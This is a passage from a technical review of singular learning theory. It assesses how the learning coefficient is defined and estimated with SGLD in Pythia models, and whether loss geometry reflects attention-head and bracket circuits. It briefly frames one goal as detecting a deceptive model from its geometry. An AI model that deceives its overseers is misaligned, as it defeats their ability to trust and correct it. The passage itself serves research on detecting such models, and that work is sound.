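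### Counting parameter settings

A simpler account of why learning favors simple functions needs no algebraic geometry. *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023) treats a network as a list of N binary parameters. Define the complexity of a function f as

c(f) = N − log₂(number of parameter settings that give f)

In a model with N = 20 bits, a function that requires particular values for 5 bits and ignores the rest can be produced by 2¹⁵ settings and has complexity 5. A function that requires particular values for 15 bits can be produced by only 2⁵ settings and has complexity 15. A random setting therefore produces the first function 1,024 times as often as the second. If training samples settings according to their loss, it will favor functions that fit well and have low complexity, c(f). One commenter dates the idea to the 1990s.

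A defender of SLT replied that this is essentially the volume definition of λ, which takes only calculus to write down. Algebraic geometry is used to calculate the value. The defender also asked how anyone would compute c(f), which depends on details such as how a computer rounds numbers.

The two accounts differ about the cross. Every point on it gives the same function, so c(f) is the same everywhere on it, whereas SLT favors the center. The post's author did not see why it matters which of these points training finds. A commenter suggested that it matters if training stops slightly short. Missing the center by 0.01 in each parameter gives a slope of 0.0001, but missing the point (0, 1) by the same amount gives about 0.01, a hundred times further from the correct answer of zero. The author answered that a grid of finite spacing would also favor the center if nearly equal functions were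 grouped together. Such a grid does not capture how the preference changes as the spacing shrinks and the dataset grows. The author doubted that this matters for real networks, since generalization had survived as developers moved to lower-precision numbers, and could think of no new prediction that SLT made possible.

That last complaint is weaker than it was in 2023. Lau and colleagues have since developed a way to estimate λ, and Carroll and colleagues used estimates of λ to explain when networks approach one solution and then leave it for another. However, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the volume itself, which is the continuous version of counting. Proponents of SLT therefore have to show that λ predicts something that a volume at a fixed tolerance does not.

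### Gradient descent and the posterior

The most common objection is that developers do not train networks by Bayesian inference. Skalse does not share this objection, and he accepts the standard reply that in experiments gradient descent finds much the same functions as Bayesian sampling. Those who give this reply often add that the parameter-function map favors some functions so heavily that small departures from exact sampling hardly affect the result.

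*My impression of singular learning theory* gives a reason to doubt this reply. It attempts to calculate the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at which SGD would match a Bayesian update on the whole dataset. The answer is roughly 2·N·B/D for N parameters, batches of B tokens and D tokens in total. For a billion parameters, batches of a million tokens and 20 billion tokens of data, that is 100,000. Learning rates in practice are far below 1. It concludes that the picture is probably missing something important.

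Some functions are also easy to express but hard to find by small steps. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant named Kaarel gives the example of determining whether a hidden subset of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. Simple linear algebra can identify the subset, but neural networks have difficulty learning it. A low λ would not help if training never gets near the solution.

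This objection has not weakened much. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) says that SLT gives a precise answer for Bayesian prediction, but calls it "a central open question" whether SLT's geometry also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

### Steam engines and stars

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two broader objections in their paper. The first is that alignment may not need theory at all. Machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no theoretical understanding of how networks generalize, and methods such as RLHF might keep working. They reply that making steam engines safe at extreme pressures eventually required thermodynamics, and that nuclear power plants could not run safely without nuclear physics. They expect advanced AI likewise to push the world into conditions that its training data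 did not cover.

The analogy supports theory in general, but it uses no feature of SLT, so it doesn't favor SLT over mean-field theory or the study of parameter-function maps that Skalse recommends. The examples are also selective, since people have sometimes achieved safety without theory. Smallpox vaccination, for example, worked for about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Thermodynamics became valuable to engineers because it made quantitative predictions about engines, so the fair test for SLT is whether it does the same for neural networks. Thermodynamics also took decades to develop, and a theory of neural networks that took as long could come too late if powerful AI arrives soon.

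The other objection is that nobody can understand networks deeply enough, so the effort should go into guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability research has already disproved the extreme form of this pessimism. Their main evidence is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time, many of which people can recognize. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who argued in 1926 that a theory of the interiors of stars was worth having, even though no telescope could reach them, because it explained what observers saw from outside.

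They admit that the level of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. Their evidence also comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed without SLT. Levine asks whether these tools recover features the network uses or impose new coordinates that only make its activity easier to describe.

### Disagreements that experiments could settle

Whether alignment needs theory is hard to test, but most of the narrower disputes depend on measurements. The last row covers the program's intended practical use, which the objections above don't address.

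| Test | Result that would favor the program | Result that would favor the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate λ in one network at effective dataset sizes that span several powers of ten | The estimate stays steady over a useful range | The estimate keeps drifting, as the exponent for w⁴ + 0.001·w² does |
| Rank the same set of functions by λ in several architectures | The order largely carries over, as one of Skalse's commenters conjectured | The order depends on the parameter-function map, as in Skalse's polynomial |
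| Measure λ for two solutions with equal training loss, then train many new networks | More networks end up at the solution with lower λ | λ does not predict the outcome, or gradient descent cannot reach the favored solution |
| Predict the same outcomes from λ, from volumes at a fixed tolerance and from mean-field theory | λ gives better predictions | The other methods do as well or better |
| Choose training data with susceptibilities and, separately, by ordinary methods | Susceptibilities change the intended behavior with fewer side effects | Ordinary methods work as well for less effort |

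## Whether the learning coefficient can be measured in large networks

The volumes that define λ exist for any network, but nobody can compute them directly for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. The estimates match the theoretical value in some networks where it is known. In language models, the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings, although some comparisons between them are more robust.

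### From a volume to an average loss

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient as

λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀))

where E is the average over samples from the local posterior. The bracket is the amount by which the loss rises, on average, when the weights move at random to nearby settings that still fit the data fairly well.

This average gives λ because the volume of settings whose excess loss is below ε is proportional to ε^λ. The volume with excess loss close to ε is therefore proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies that volume by exp(−nβ·ε). The average of ε under this product is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. With nβ = 1,000, for example, the average excess loss is 0.0005 for K = w² and 0.00025 for K = w⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n the estimate's bias vanishes as the dataset grows, provided the samples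 come from the posterior.

SGLD supplies approximate samples in five steps:

1. Start at the trained weights w₀ and record the loss there.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch, and move the weights downhill by η/2 times nβ times the gradient, where η is the step size.
3. Pull the weights back toward w₀ by η/2 times γ times their distance from it.
4. Add an independent random number with variance η to every weight.
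5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, discard an initial stretch called the burn-in, and average the batch losses from the rest. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

Researchers have estimated the learning coefficient, λ, in very different kinds of network. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks, where theory gives the true λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated λ in Pythia, an open family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tried the estimator's standard settings on Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, to find out how far they move the weights.

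| Setting | Effect of a higher value | Deep linear networks | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-1B, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, nβ | Samples stay at lower loss | about 72,000 | 30 | 636 or 1,700 |
| Pull, γ | Samples stay closer to w₀ | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Step size, η | Faster exploration, more risk of divergence | varied | 0.000003 | 0.00001 or 0.0001 |
| Batch size | Less noisy gradients | 500 | 32 | 8 |
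| Steps per chain | More time to settle | 50,000 | 100 | 160 |
| Chains (separate runs) | Less random error | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sampling runs on deep linear networks were hundreds of times longer than those on language models and used a far higher inverse temperature. Accurate estimates on deep linear networks therefore don't guarantee that the estimates on language models are accurate.

### Networks with a known answer

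A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear function between them. The two-weight network u·v·x is the smallest example. The network can only compute a linear function, however many layers it has, but the set of weights that compute a given function has a complicated shape. Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient λ at the most degenerate points of that set.

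An early test, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), reported that SGLD recovered the true coefficient in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a weakness in a similar experiment by Lau and colleagues, which generated weights at random and compared the estimates with the lowest λ of any perfect solution. That value is only a lower bound on λ at a random solution. For their own benchmark, Hitchcock and Hoogland construct weights whose exact λ they can calculate. In networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, they tested only the most degenerate solutions. They tested typical, less degenerate solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the true λ takes too long in larger ones.

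They compared five samplers: plain SGLD; RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients; and SGHMC and SGNHT, which give the weights momentum. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million parameters and smaller at 100 million. In the networks of up to 10,000 parameters, SGHMC and SGNHT did best, so the best sampler may depend on the size of the network.

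Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum, whereas AdamSGLD gets worse gradually. They also tested plain SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, in a small four-layer language model. There, plain SGLD with too large a step size could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning.

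No theorem explains why the samplers work. The standard convergence proofs assume that the slope of the log posterior grows at most in proportion to the distance from some point. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the slope can grow as the cube of the distance. Mathematicians have proved that growth faster than linear makes the chain diverge in the version of the algorithm that uses the full dataset at every step. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the samplers' success an open theoretical problem and think the answer depends on which region the chains effectively explore.

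Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. In these networks λ is always half the local codimension (roughly, the number of independent constraints a perfect solution must satisfy). In other models λ can be lower. For example, the loss K = w⁴ imposes one constraint, w = 0, but has λ = 1/4 rather than 1/2. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a sampler would detect this kind of flatness in a language model.

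### How far the samples travel

The estimator is supposed to describe the surroundings of one trained network. Ji and colleagues tested whether its samples stay there, using Pythia-1B on the task of predicting closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. They treated the model as effectively unchanged only if its predictions, loss and accuracy stayed within strict limits and no group of weights moved by more than half its typical size. The predictions could diverge by at most 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

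Plain SGLD was run on five components and on the whole model, at four points in training, with two chains each. None of the 48 chains ended within the limits under any combination of standard settings. With the smaller step size and nβ = 636, the weights moved by a median of 3 times their typical size, and the predictions changed by 1.56 nats. With the larger step size, the weights moved by about 7 times their typical size, and the chains for the whole model and the larger components diverged.

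The noise causes most of this movement. Over 160 steps of size 0.00001, it shifts each weight by about 0.04, which is several times the size of a typical weight in this model. A longer run would not help, because with γ = 100 and no gradient, each weight's typical distance from its starting point would eventually grow to 1/√γ = 0.1.

A stronger pull keeps the chains close: with γ at 1,000,000 and a tiny step size, all 48 stayed within the limits. But Ji and colleagues calculate that at about γ = 700,000 the gradient of the loss already has a negligible influence on where the weights go. The chain then samples only the prior, which is random noise around w₀ whose shape doesn't depend on the data. They conclude that tuning the chain cannot solve the problem, and in their own measurements they impose the limits on the samples directly.

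With the smaller step size, the standard settings also produced negative estimates, with medians of −172 at nβ = 636 and −544 at nβ = 1,700. These impossible values arose because SGLD trained the model on the bracket data while sampling, so the loss fell below its starting value. The theory assumes that w₀ is a minimum of the loss, but Pythia-1B was trained on general text and was still far from a minimum on brackets. The negative estimates may therefore have little bearing on estimates made on a model's own training data.

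Urdshals and colleagues did use such data, along with RMSProp preconditioning, so the bracket experiment does not directly test their method. But their estimates for Pythia, which are in the hundreds with nβ = 30, raise a similar concern. By the estimator's formula, a value of 100 means that the average loss rose by 100/30, or 3.3 nats per token (a word or piece of a word). The sampled networks would then give the correct token, on geometric average, about 1/28 of the probability that the original model gave it, so their behavior would no longer be close to the original's.

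### Temperature and curvature

Suppose the loss near w₀ is an exact quadratic bowl with curvature μᵢ in direction i. Write τ for nβ and r for 1/√γ, the typical distance that the pull alone allows. The samples in direction i then have variance 1/(τμᵢ + 1/r²). Multiplying half the curvature by this variance and by τ, and adding up the directions, gives the formula that Ji and colleagues use for the estimate:

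λ̂ = ½ · Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

A direction contributes almost 1/2 to the estimate when τr²μ is much larger than 1, and almost nothing when it is much smaller. If τr²μ is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the estimate is ½ · (0.990 + 0.010) = 0.50. If τ is ten thousand times larger, these become 1,000,000 and 100, and the estimate is ½ · (1.000 + 0.990) = 0.995. The true λ is 1 because the loss curves in both directions, but at the smaller τ the shallow direction adds almost as little to the estimate as a flat one would.

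In effect, the estimator counts the directions whose curvature exceeds 1/(τr²). If a network had some steeply curved directions, some exactly flat ones and nothing in between, the count would stay the same over a wide range of temperatures, and researchers could report that value. Ji and colleagues looked for such a plateau by measuring the curvature of all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 saved checkpoints. The table gives the median growth in the count for each tenfold increase in τr².

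| Increase in τr² | Growth of the count |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3.9 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4.0 times |
| 1 million to 10 million | 6.7 times |
| 10 million to 100 million | 8.4 times |

At a plateau the growth would be 1, but here it speeds up because additional nearly flat directions keep coming into range. One would expect this steady drift from Vaintrob's objection about approximate singularities, although the evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

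The formula also suggests that the estimate may add little to the Fisher information, whose eigenvalues are the μᵢ. When τr²μ is small in every direction, the estimate is ½τr² times the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the μᵢ. At τr² = 10, Ji and colleagues compared their sampled estimates with the trace across the 144 components of the final model. The rank correlation was 0.997, so the two measures ranked the components almost identically. At τr² = 10,000 the estimate no longer follows the trace, but the quadratic formula still describes it well. In the median case, the leading correction for non-quadratic terms in the loss was 0.032% of the estimate.

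λ can reflect more than curvature, as it does at the center of the cross and in the most degenerate deep linear networks. Samplers recover λ in those networks. In Pythia-1B, however, the information beyond curvature was almost undetectable while the model's predictions stayed the same, so a researcher could have obtained nearly all of the estimate from the curvature without sampling.

In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) proposes a way to measure the missing part without SGLD. The method finds a direction in which the network has become flat, moves the weights a distance t in that direction, and tracks how fast the Fisher information grows. If the loss behaves like w^(2k), the Fisher information grows in proportion to t^(2(k−1)), so k can be calculated from the slope on a log-log plot. The direction's own coefficient is 1/(2k). In one transformer block, the theoretical value of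 k was 2 and the method gave 1.95.

This method works only where training has left a clean flat direction, and Shirodkar reports that standard optimizers can leave a deep network's flat structure too diffuse. Calculating λ for the whole network also requires knowing whether to add the directions' coefficients or take only the smallest, as in Watanabe's rules for sums and products. Shirodkar matched the overall λ to known values in small constructed models, but not in a large trained network.

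### Compressibility as an outside check

Nobody has computed the true λ of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates against how well models tolerate quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. This tolerance should depend on λ, because if many nearby weight settings work equally well, coarse rounding should not harm the model. They measured it by finding the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

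Their informal derivation divides the d-dimensional parameter space into a grid with spacing h, so each cell has volume h^d. A cell should be no larger than the region of good settings, whose volume is about ε^λ. Each weight then needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits, so models with higher λ need finer grids.

They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. The threshold rose with the estimated λ, and the relation was close to linear over selected ranges of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98). Other forms of compression gave weaker support. When they replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, compressibility mostly followed the estimated λ, but the relation leveled off late in the training of the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with λ.

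The quantization result is good evidence that the estimates are not just noise, but weaker evidence that they measure λ. In most of these models, the estimate and the threshold both rise steadily during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the threshold against the training step gives similar curves. Two quantities that both rise smoothly will often fit a straight line when plotted against each other. Curvature could also explain the result, since rounding moves the weights slightly, which harms a model more when its loss is steeply curved. The experiments do not include the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature, for comparison.

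The fit also doesn't confirm the size of the estimates. With λ = 300, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the derivation gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight, which is absurdly low. At most, the derivation can account for the trend. Urdshals and colleagues themselves say that one serious problem with current practice is that it gives values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters.

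One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data center GPU. Its four chains of 100 steps processed about 26 million tokens. That is practical for a few checkpoints of a whole model. Estimating λ separately for a thousand components, at 3.5 hours each, would take almost five months on one GPU, and frontier models are much larger. Tuning adds to the time because the step size has to suit the model. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for their smallest model and 0.000003 for their largest.

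### Absolute values and comparisons

Seemingly minor choices can considerably change the absolute value of an estimate. In one set of runs on Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared averaging over every step with averaging over only the last 60. Using only the last 60 steps gave values 1.89 times as high in the median case. The loss was still rising during those steps in 90% of the runs, so the chains had not settled. An error of this size matters for the shortcut calculation, which depends on the actual difference in λ between the aligned solution and the shortcut. Multiplying a difference of 100 by 1.89 moves the tipping point from 117,000 examples to about 234,000.

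The same change of averaging method hardly affected the order of the components, with a median rank correlation of 0.994. In a separate sampling experiment, doubling or halving the temperature or the radius r also left the order nearly unchanged, although the values changed almost in proportion to τr². For deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates put two networks in the right order, and found that the adaptive samplers got the order right at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

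Comparisons between training runs have also given sensible results. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum produced lower estimates of the learning coefficient and better accuracy on new images. Most of the runs fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the training loss alone would not have revealed these differences.

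The direction of a difference between two estimates is more trustworthy than its size. In the small deep linear networks, plain SGLD estimates were accurate at typical solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones, while RMSPropSGLD estimates were too high at typical solutions. Both errors exaggerate the gap between more and less degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the RMSPropSGLD error.

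Even the order can reverse if the temperature changes enough. Consider one component with a single steep direction, μ = 1, and another with ten shallow directions, μ = 0.01 each. The quadratic formula gives these estimates:

| τr² | One steep direction | Ten shallow directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 4.95 |

The first component looks more complex at the top of the table and much simpler at the bottom. Holding the settings fixed makes a comparison consistent, but it doesn't show which row is relevant. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, and even then they only hypothesize that temperature does not distort the comparisons. Comparing λ between architectures is harder still, because the models differ in typical weight size and need different step sizes.

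## Whether loss geometry reflects what a network computes

Proponents of SLT hope to use the shape of the loss around each network to tell apart networks that fit the same data with different algorithms. Their claim that this geometry reflects computation can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Geometric measurements and facts about the algorithm tend to vary together | Choosing which components or training stages to inspect |
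| Determination | The algorithm fixes the geometry | Predicting which of two known algorithms the posterior favors |
| Recovery | Different algorithms have different geometries, and researchers can work back from the geometry to the algorithm | Identifying an unknown algorithm |

The claim that a network's algorithm determines its local loss geometry is trivial if "the algorithm" means the full list of weights, because the weights and the data together fix the loss nearby. The claim is interesting only if a much shorter description of the algorithm is enough to determine the geometry. To detect a deceptive model from its geometry, researchers would need to infer its algorithm from that geometry, or at least find a correlation between the two strong enough to separate deceptive models from aligned ones.

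### Turing machines with read errors

The best theoretical support comes from work on Turing machines rather than neural networks. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other by reading that machine's rules, called its code, from a separate tape. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) let the universal machine misread the code with some probability. These error probabilities are continuous parameters, so programs have a loss landscape just as networks do. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) had already used such a landscape to argue that programs that solve a task are not isolated points in it.

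A program that answers every input correctly is at a minimum of the loss, where all the error probabilities are zero. The curvature there depends on which misreadings would change an answer. For parameter i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that kind makes the answer to x wrong. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a simpler polynomial H, which has the same λ and the same directions of zero curvature, and prove that

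½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = the average over x of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)

If a misreading never changes an answer on its own, the loss has zero curvature in its direction. If two misreadings spoil the answers to the same inputs in the same proportions, together they produce only one curved direction.

The main example is a program that accepts any string containing an A. The program runs for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. Its code has 30 parameters, and for 24 of them a single misreading never changes an answer. Three of the remaining six matter only for the string BA, where each can stop the program from finding the A. One makes the program fail to accept when it reads an A, and the other two make it stay put or move left after a B, when it should move right. Their counts for BA are 1, 2 and 1, so together they give one curved direction, and the whole program has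 four.

In this example, the geometry depends on how the program works as well as on its answers. Two programs that give the same answers can have different λ, and with enough data the posterior favors the one with the lower λ. This idea underlies structural Bayesianism, which Murfet and Troiani, like Hoogland, offer as a hypothesis that may extend to neural networks.

Their result supports determination, but only for a given way of running programs. A universal machine could recognize part of a program and look up the result instead of computing it, and the structure of that part would then not affect the geometry. Murfet and Troiani also say that most ways of making programs continuous would give no deep relation between geometry and structure. They designed theirs so that the relation would hold. The theorems do not cover neural networks, whose parameters were not designed for this purpose.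 The example also does not demonstrate recovery, because Murfet and Troiani already knew the program when they interpreted the curvature.

### One coefficient and many

Nobody could recover an algorithm from λ alone, because very different computations can have the same value. In a simple example from Ji and colleagues, a component adds s·θ to the mean of a noisy output, with θ = 1 and noise of variance 1. Its λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s. Removing the component changes the predictions by s²/2 nats, which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s is 10. λ shows that the data constrain θ, but not how much the component matters.

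Measuring components one at a time can also miss a role that they share. Suppose two components produce the output a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. If only one can vary, the loss is constant and λ is 0. If both can vary, the loss has the form u²·v², where u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b. Its minima form the same cross as in the u·v·x network, and λ is 1/2.

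Refined LLCs replace the single coefficient with many. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds, which can be combined. A weight-refined LLC measures how quickly the volume of good settings for one component's weights shrinks, with the rest of the network held fixed. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can then compare these values across components, datasets and training checkpoints. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) later measured susceptibilities, which they describe as a kind of rate of change of a component's coefficient as the data shift.

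### Attention heads in a small language model

Wang and colleagues tested refined LLCs on the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They classified each head by which tokens it attended to and which predictions got worse when they removed it, without using the LLC. Two heads attended to the previous token and one to the current token. Two were induction heads, which continue a phrase that has already occurred in the text. The other 11 mostly memorized common sequences of tokens, and the researchers called them multigram heads.

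Wang and colleagues then gave a clustering algorithm only the curves of each head's LLC over training. Its groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher LLCs at the end of training. The sample was small, with eight curves per layer, and they chose the number of clusters by eye. The clusters mostly carried over to three more training runs, though in one run the algorithm grouped a previous-token head with the current-token heads.

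The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on general text, but data refinement revealed that one had a much higher LLC than the other on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that the head with the higher LLC had specialized in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

Refined LLCs also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit they had not known about. Partway through training, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads, measured on simple sequences, began to fall. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were storing fewer memorized sequences and instead passing information to the second layer. Interventions supported this by showing that a second-layer head that closes brackets came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the expected time.

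These results show a correlation that was useful for discovery, but the clusters only show which heads are alike. Researchers needed other methods to find out what the heads do. Wang and colleagues also say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone. They needed the training curves, which someone with only a finished model would not have.

Simpler measurements gave some of the same information. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different text and recorded how much the loss rose. This ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the LLC did. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, gave a similar order. Its curves over training partly separated the types of head, but they were noisier and less clear in the second layer. The LLC may have done better because it measures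 more than curvature, or just because its estimates were less noisy.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested whether SLT's geometry matches an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model, and they describe this as the first such test. They gave Pythia-1B the bracket task from their sampling tests, chosen because a simple algorithm solves it. The algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and always closes the most recent one, so researchers know exactly which intermediate quantities to look for. The model is only moderately good at the task. With four types of bracket, it gave the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets that the rules also allowed.

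Ji and colleagues found the circuit without using any geometry. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. The researchers removed and restored these components, tested what information they carried, and assigned 26 of the 144 to a five-stage circuit.

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode each bracket | The MLP and all eight heads of the first layer |
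| Update the stack | Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers |
| Read which type of bracket to close | Five heads in later layers |
| Convert the type into a closing bracket | One MLP |
| Shape the final prediction | The last three MLPs |

An intervention on new strings supported this account. When Ji and colleagues removed the stack-representing part of the signal from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

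They then compared the geometry of all 144 components with each component's causal effect at 154 training checkpoints. A component's causal effect is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. They measured geometry mainly with the Fisher trace. It is reasonable to expect the Fisher trace and causal effect to agree, because both depend on how strongly the later parts of the model respond to the component's output.

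At the final checkpoint, the 144 components' local LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their causal effects. To compare timing, Ji and colleagues correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace with changes in its causal effect between neighboring checkpoints, controlling for changes in the loss, the scale of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. The median was 0.56 for the circuit components and 0.49 for the others.

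### Shared trends and output strength

A correlation of 0.51 could arise because the whole model changes at certain times, even if a component's trace contains no information specific to that component. Ji and colleagues checked this by pairing each component's geometry with the causal effects of other components. The table gives median correlations between changes, and the lower two rows also control for the Fisher trace.

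| Geometric measure | With the component's own causal effect | With the median effect across the model | With a random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Output strength | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace followed the model-wide trend about as closely as it followed that component's own effect. The trace carried some information specific to the component, since for 82% of components it correlated more strongly with their own effect than with a typical other component's. But a jump in the trace is better evidence of change in the model as a whole than of change in that component.

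A component's trace depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attributed only 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights, with 44% coming from later parts of the model and 35% from earlier parts.

Output strength is the curvature of the loss as the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation between the Fisher trace and causal effect fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Output strength itself had a correlation of 0.97 with causal effect, but scaling an output down by a few percent is a small version of removing it, so this mostly shows that small and large interventions give similar results. Computing output strength also requires no posterior or learning coefficient.

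The count of constrained directions is the LLC estimate at a high inverse temperature, and it is the closest of the three measures to λ. It was fairly specific to each component, but its correlation with causal effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the known circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important by acting more strongly in directions that were already constrained. Similarly, in the s·θ example, increasing s from 1 to 3 makes both the curvature and the effect of removing the component nine times as large, but λ stays at 1/2.

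All these findings are correlations. Testing whether the algorithm determines the geometry would require several networks known to run the same algorithm, and Ji and colleagues studied one network. They also found the circuit before comparing the geometry with it, so they did not recover the circuit from the geometry.

Even the correlation may not extend far beyond artificial strings. When Ji and colleagues used brackets in natural text, the correlation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. They note that they had not identified the circuit for natural text, but that doesn't obviously explain the drop, because the correlation is between geometry and the effect of removing each component, and doesn't depend on which components belong to the circuit. The result on natural text is more relevant to monitoring a deployed model.

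### Information beyond curvature

The Fisher trace, the count and output strength can all be calculated from ordinary curvature. SLT's distinctive contribution would be in what curvature leaves out. In Pythia-1B, however, the leading correction for non-quadratic terms did not help explain when a component mattered. Ji and colleagues found that a component tended, if anything, to matter less at checkpoints where its correction was larger. The median correlation between a component's correction and its causal effect over training was −0.24, and between changes in the two it was −0.07.

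The correction did correlate with the standard SGLD estimates (0.50), although the SGLD samples had moved too far to preserve the model's behavior. The SGLD estimates also correlated (0.46) with how well a simple probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal activity, but none of the local measurements did. The SGLD estimates may therefore contain some information about learning, but it is hard to say what.

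Ji and colleagues needed more than curvature only for interactions between components. For 43 pairs of circuit components, they measured how far the model's response to changing both differed from anything the two separate responses could produce. They compared this with the extra effect of removing both together. After they controlled for curvature, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for matched control pairs.

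This result is weak, and λ would not have revealed it. In a small model that Ji and colleagues solve exactly, two components each affect the output and also interact with strength κ. The Fisher matrix is the same for every κ, as is λ, which equals 1. But as κ increases from 0 to 2, the extra effect of removing both components grows from 0 to 1.3 nats.

There is still a theoretical reason to look beyond curvature. Murfet and Troiani show that when a Turing machine corrects its own errors, many of the low-order terms in its loss vanish. For example, if a program stores an instruction three times and follows the majority, no single misreading changes its answer. The loss then has zero curvature in the directions that correspond to these misreadings, and the instruction's effect on the loss appears only in higher-order terms.

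The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B similarly compensate for each other, since removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight (0.03). Ji and colleagues had predicted that the heads' joint LLC estimate would be lower than the sum of their separate estimates, and it was 5.8% lower. For two parameters that have exactly the same effect, as in K = (u + v)², the true joint λ is 50% lower than the sum of their separate values.

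## Whether learning coefficients predict what training selects and when it changes

Even if the LLC cannot identify a network's algorithm, it might show when training replaces one algorithm with another. Developers could use changes in the LLC to divide a finished training run into stages, to detect changes that don't appear in the loss, or to anticipate changes in a network's behavior. Studies of small networks give good evidence that the LLC can mark stages and some evidence that it can detect changes missing from the loss. The evidence that it can predict changes in behavior is much weaker.

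### Marking stages after the fact

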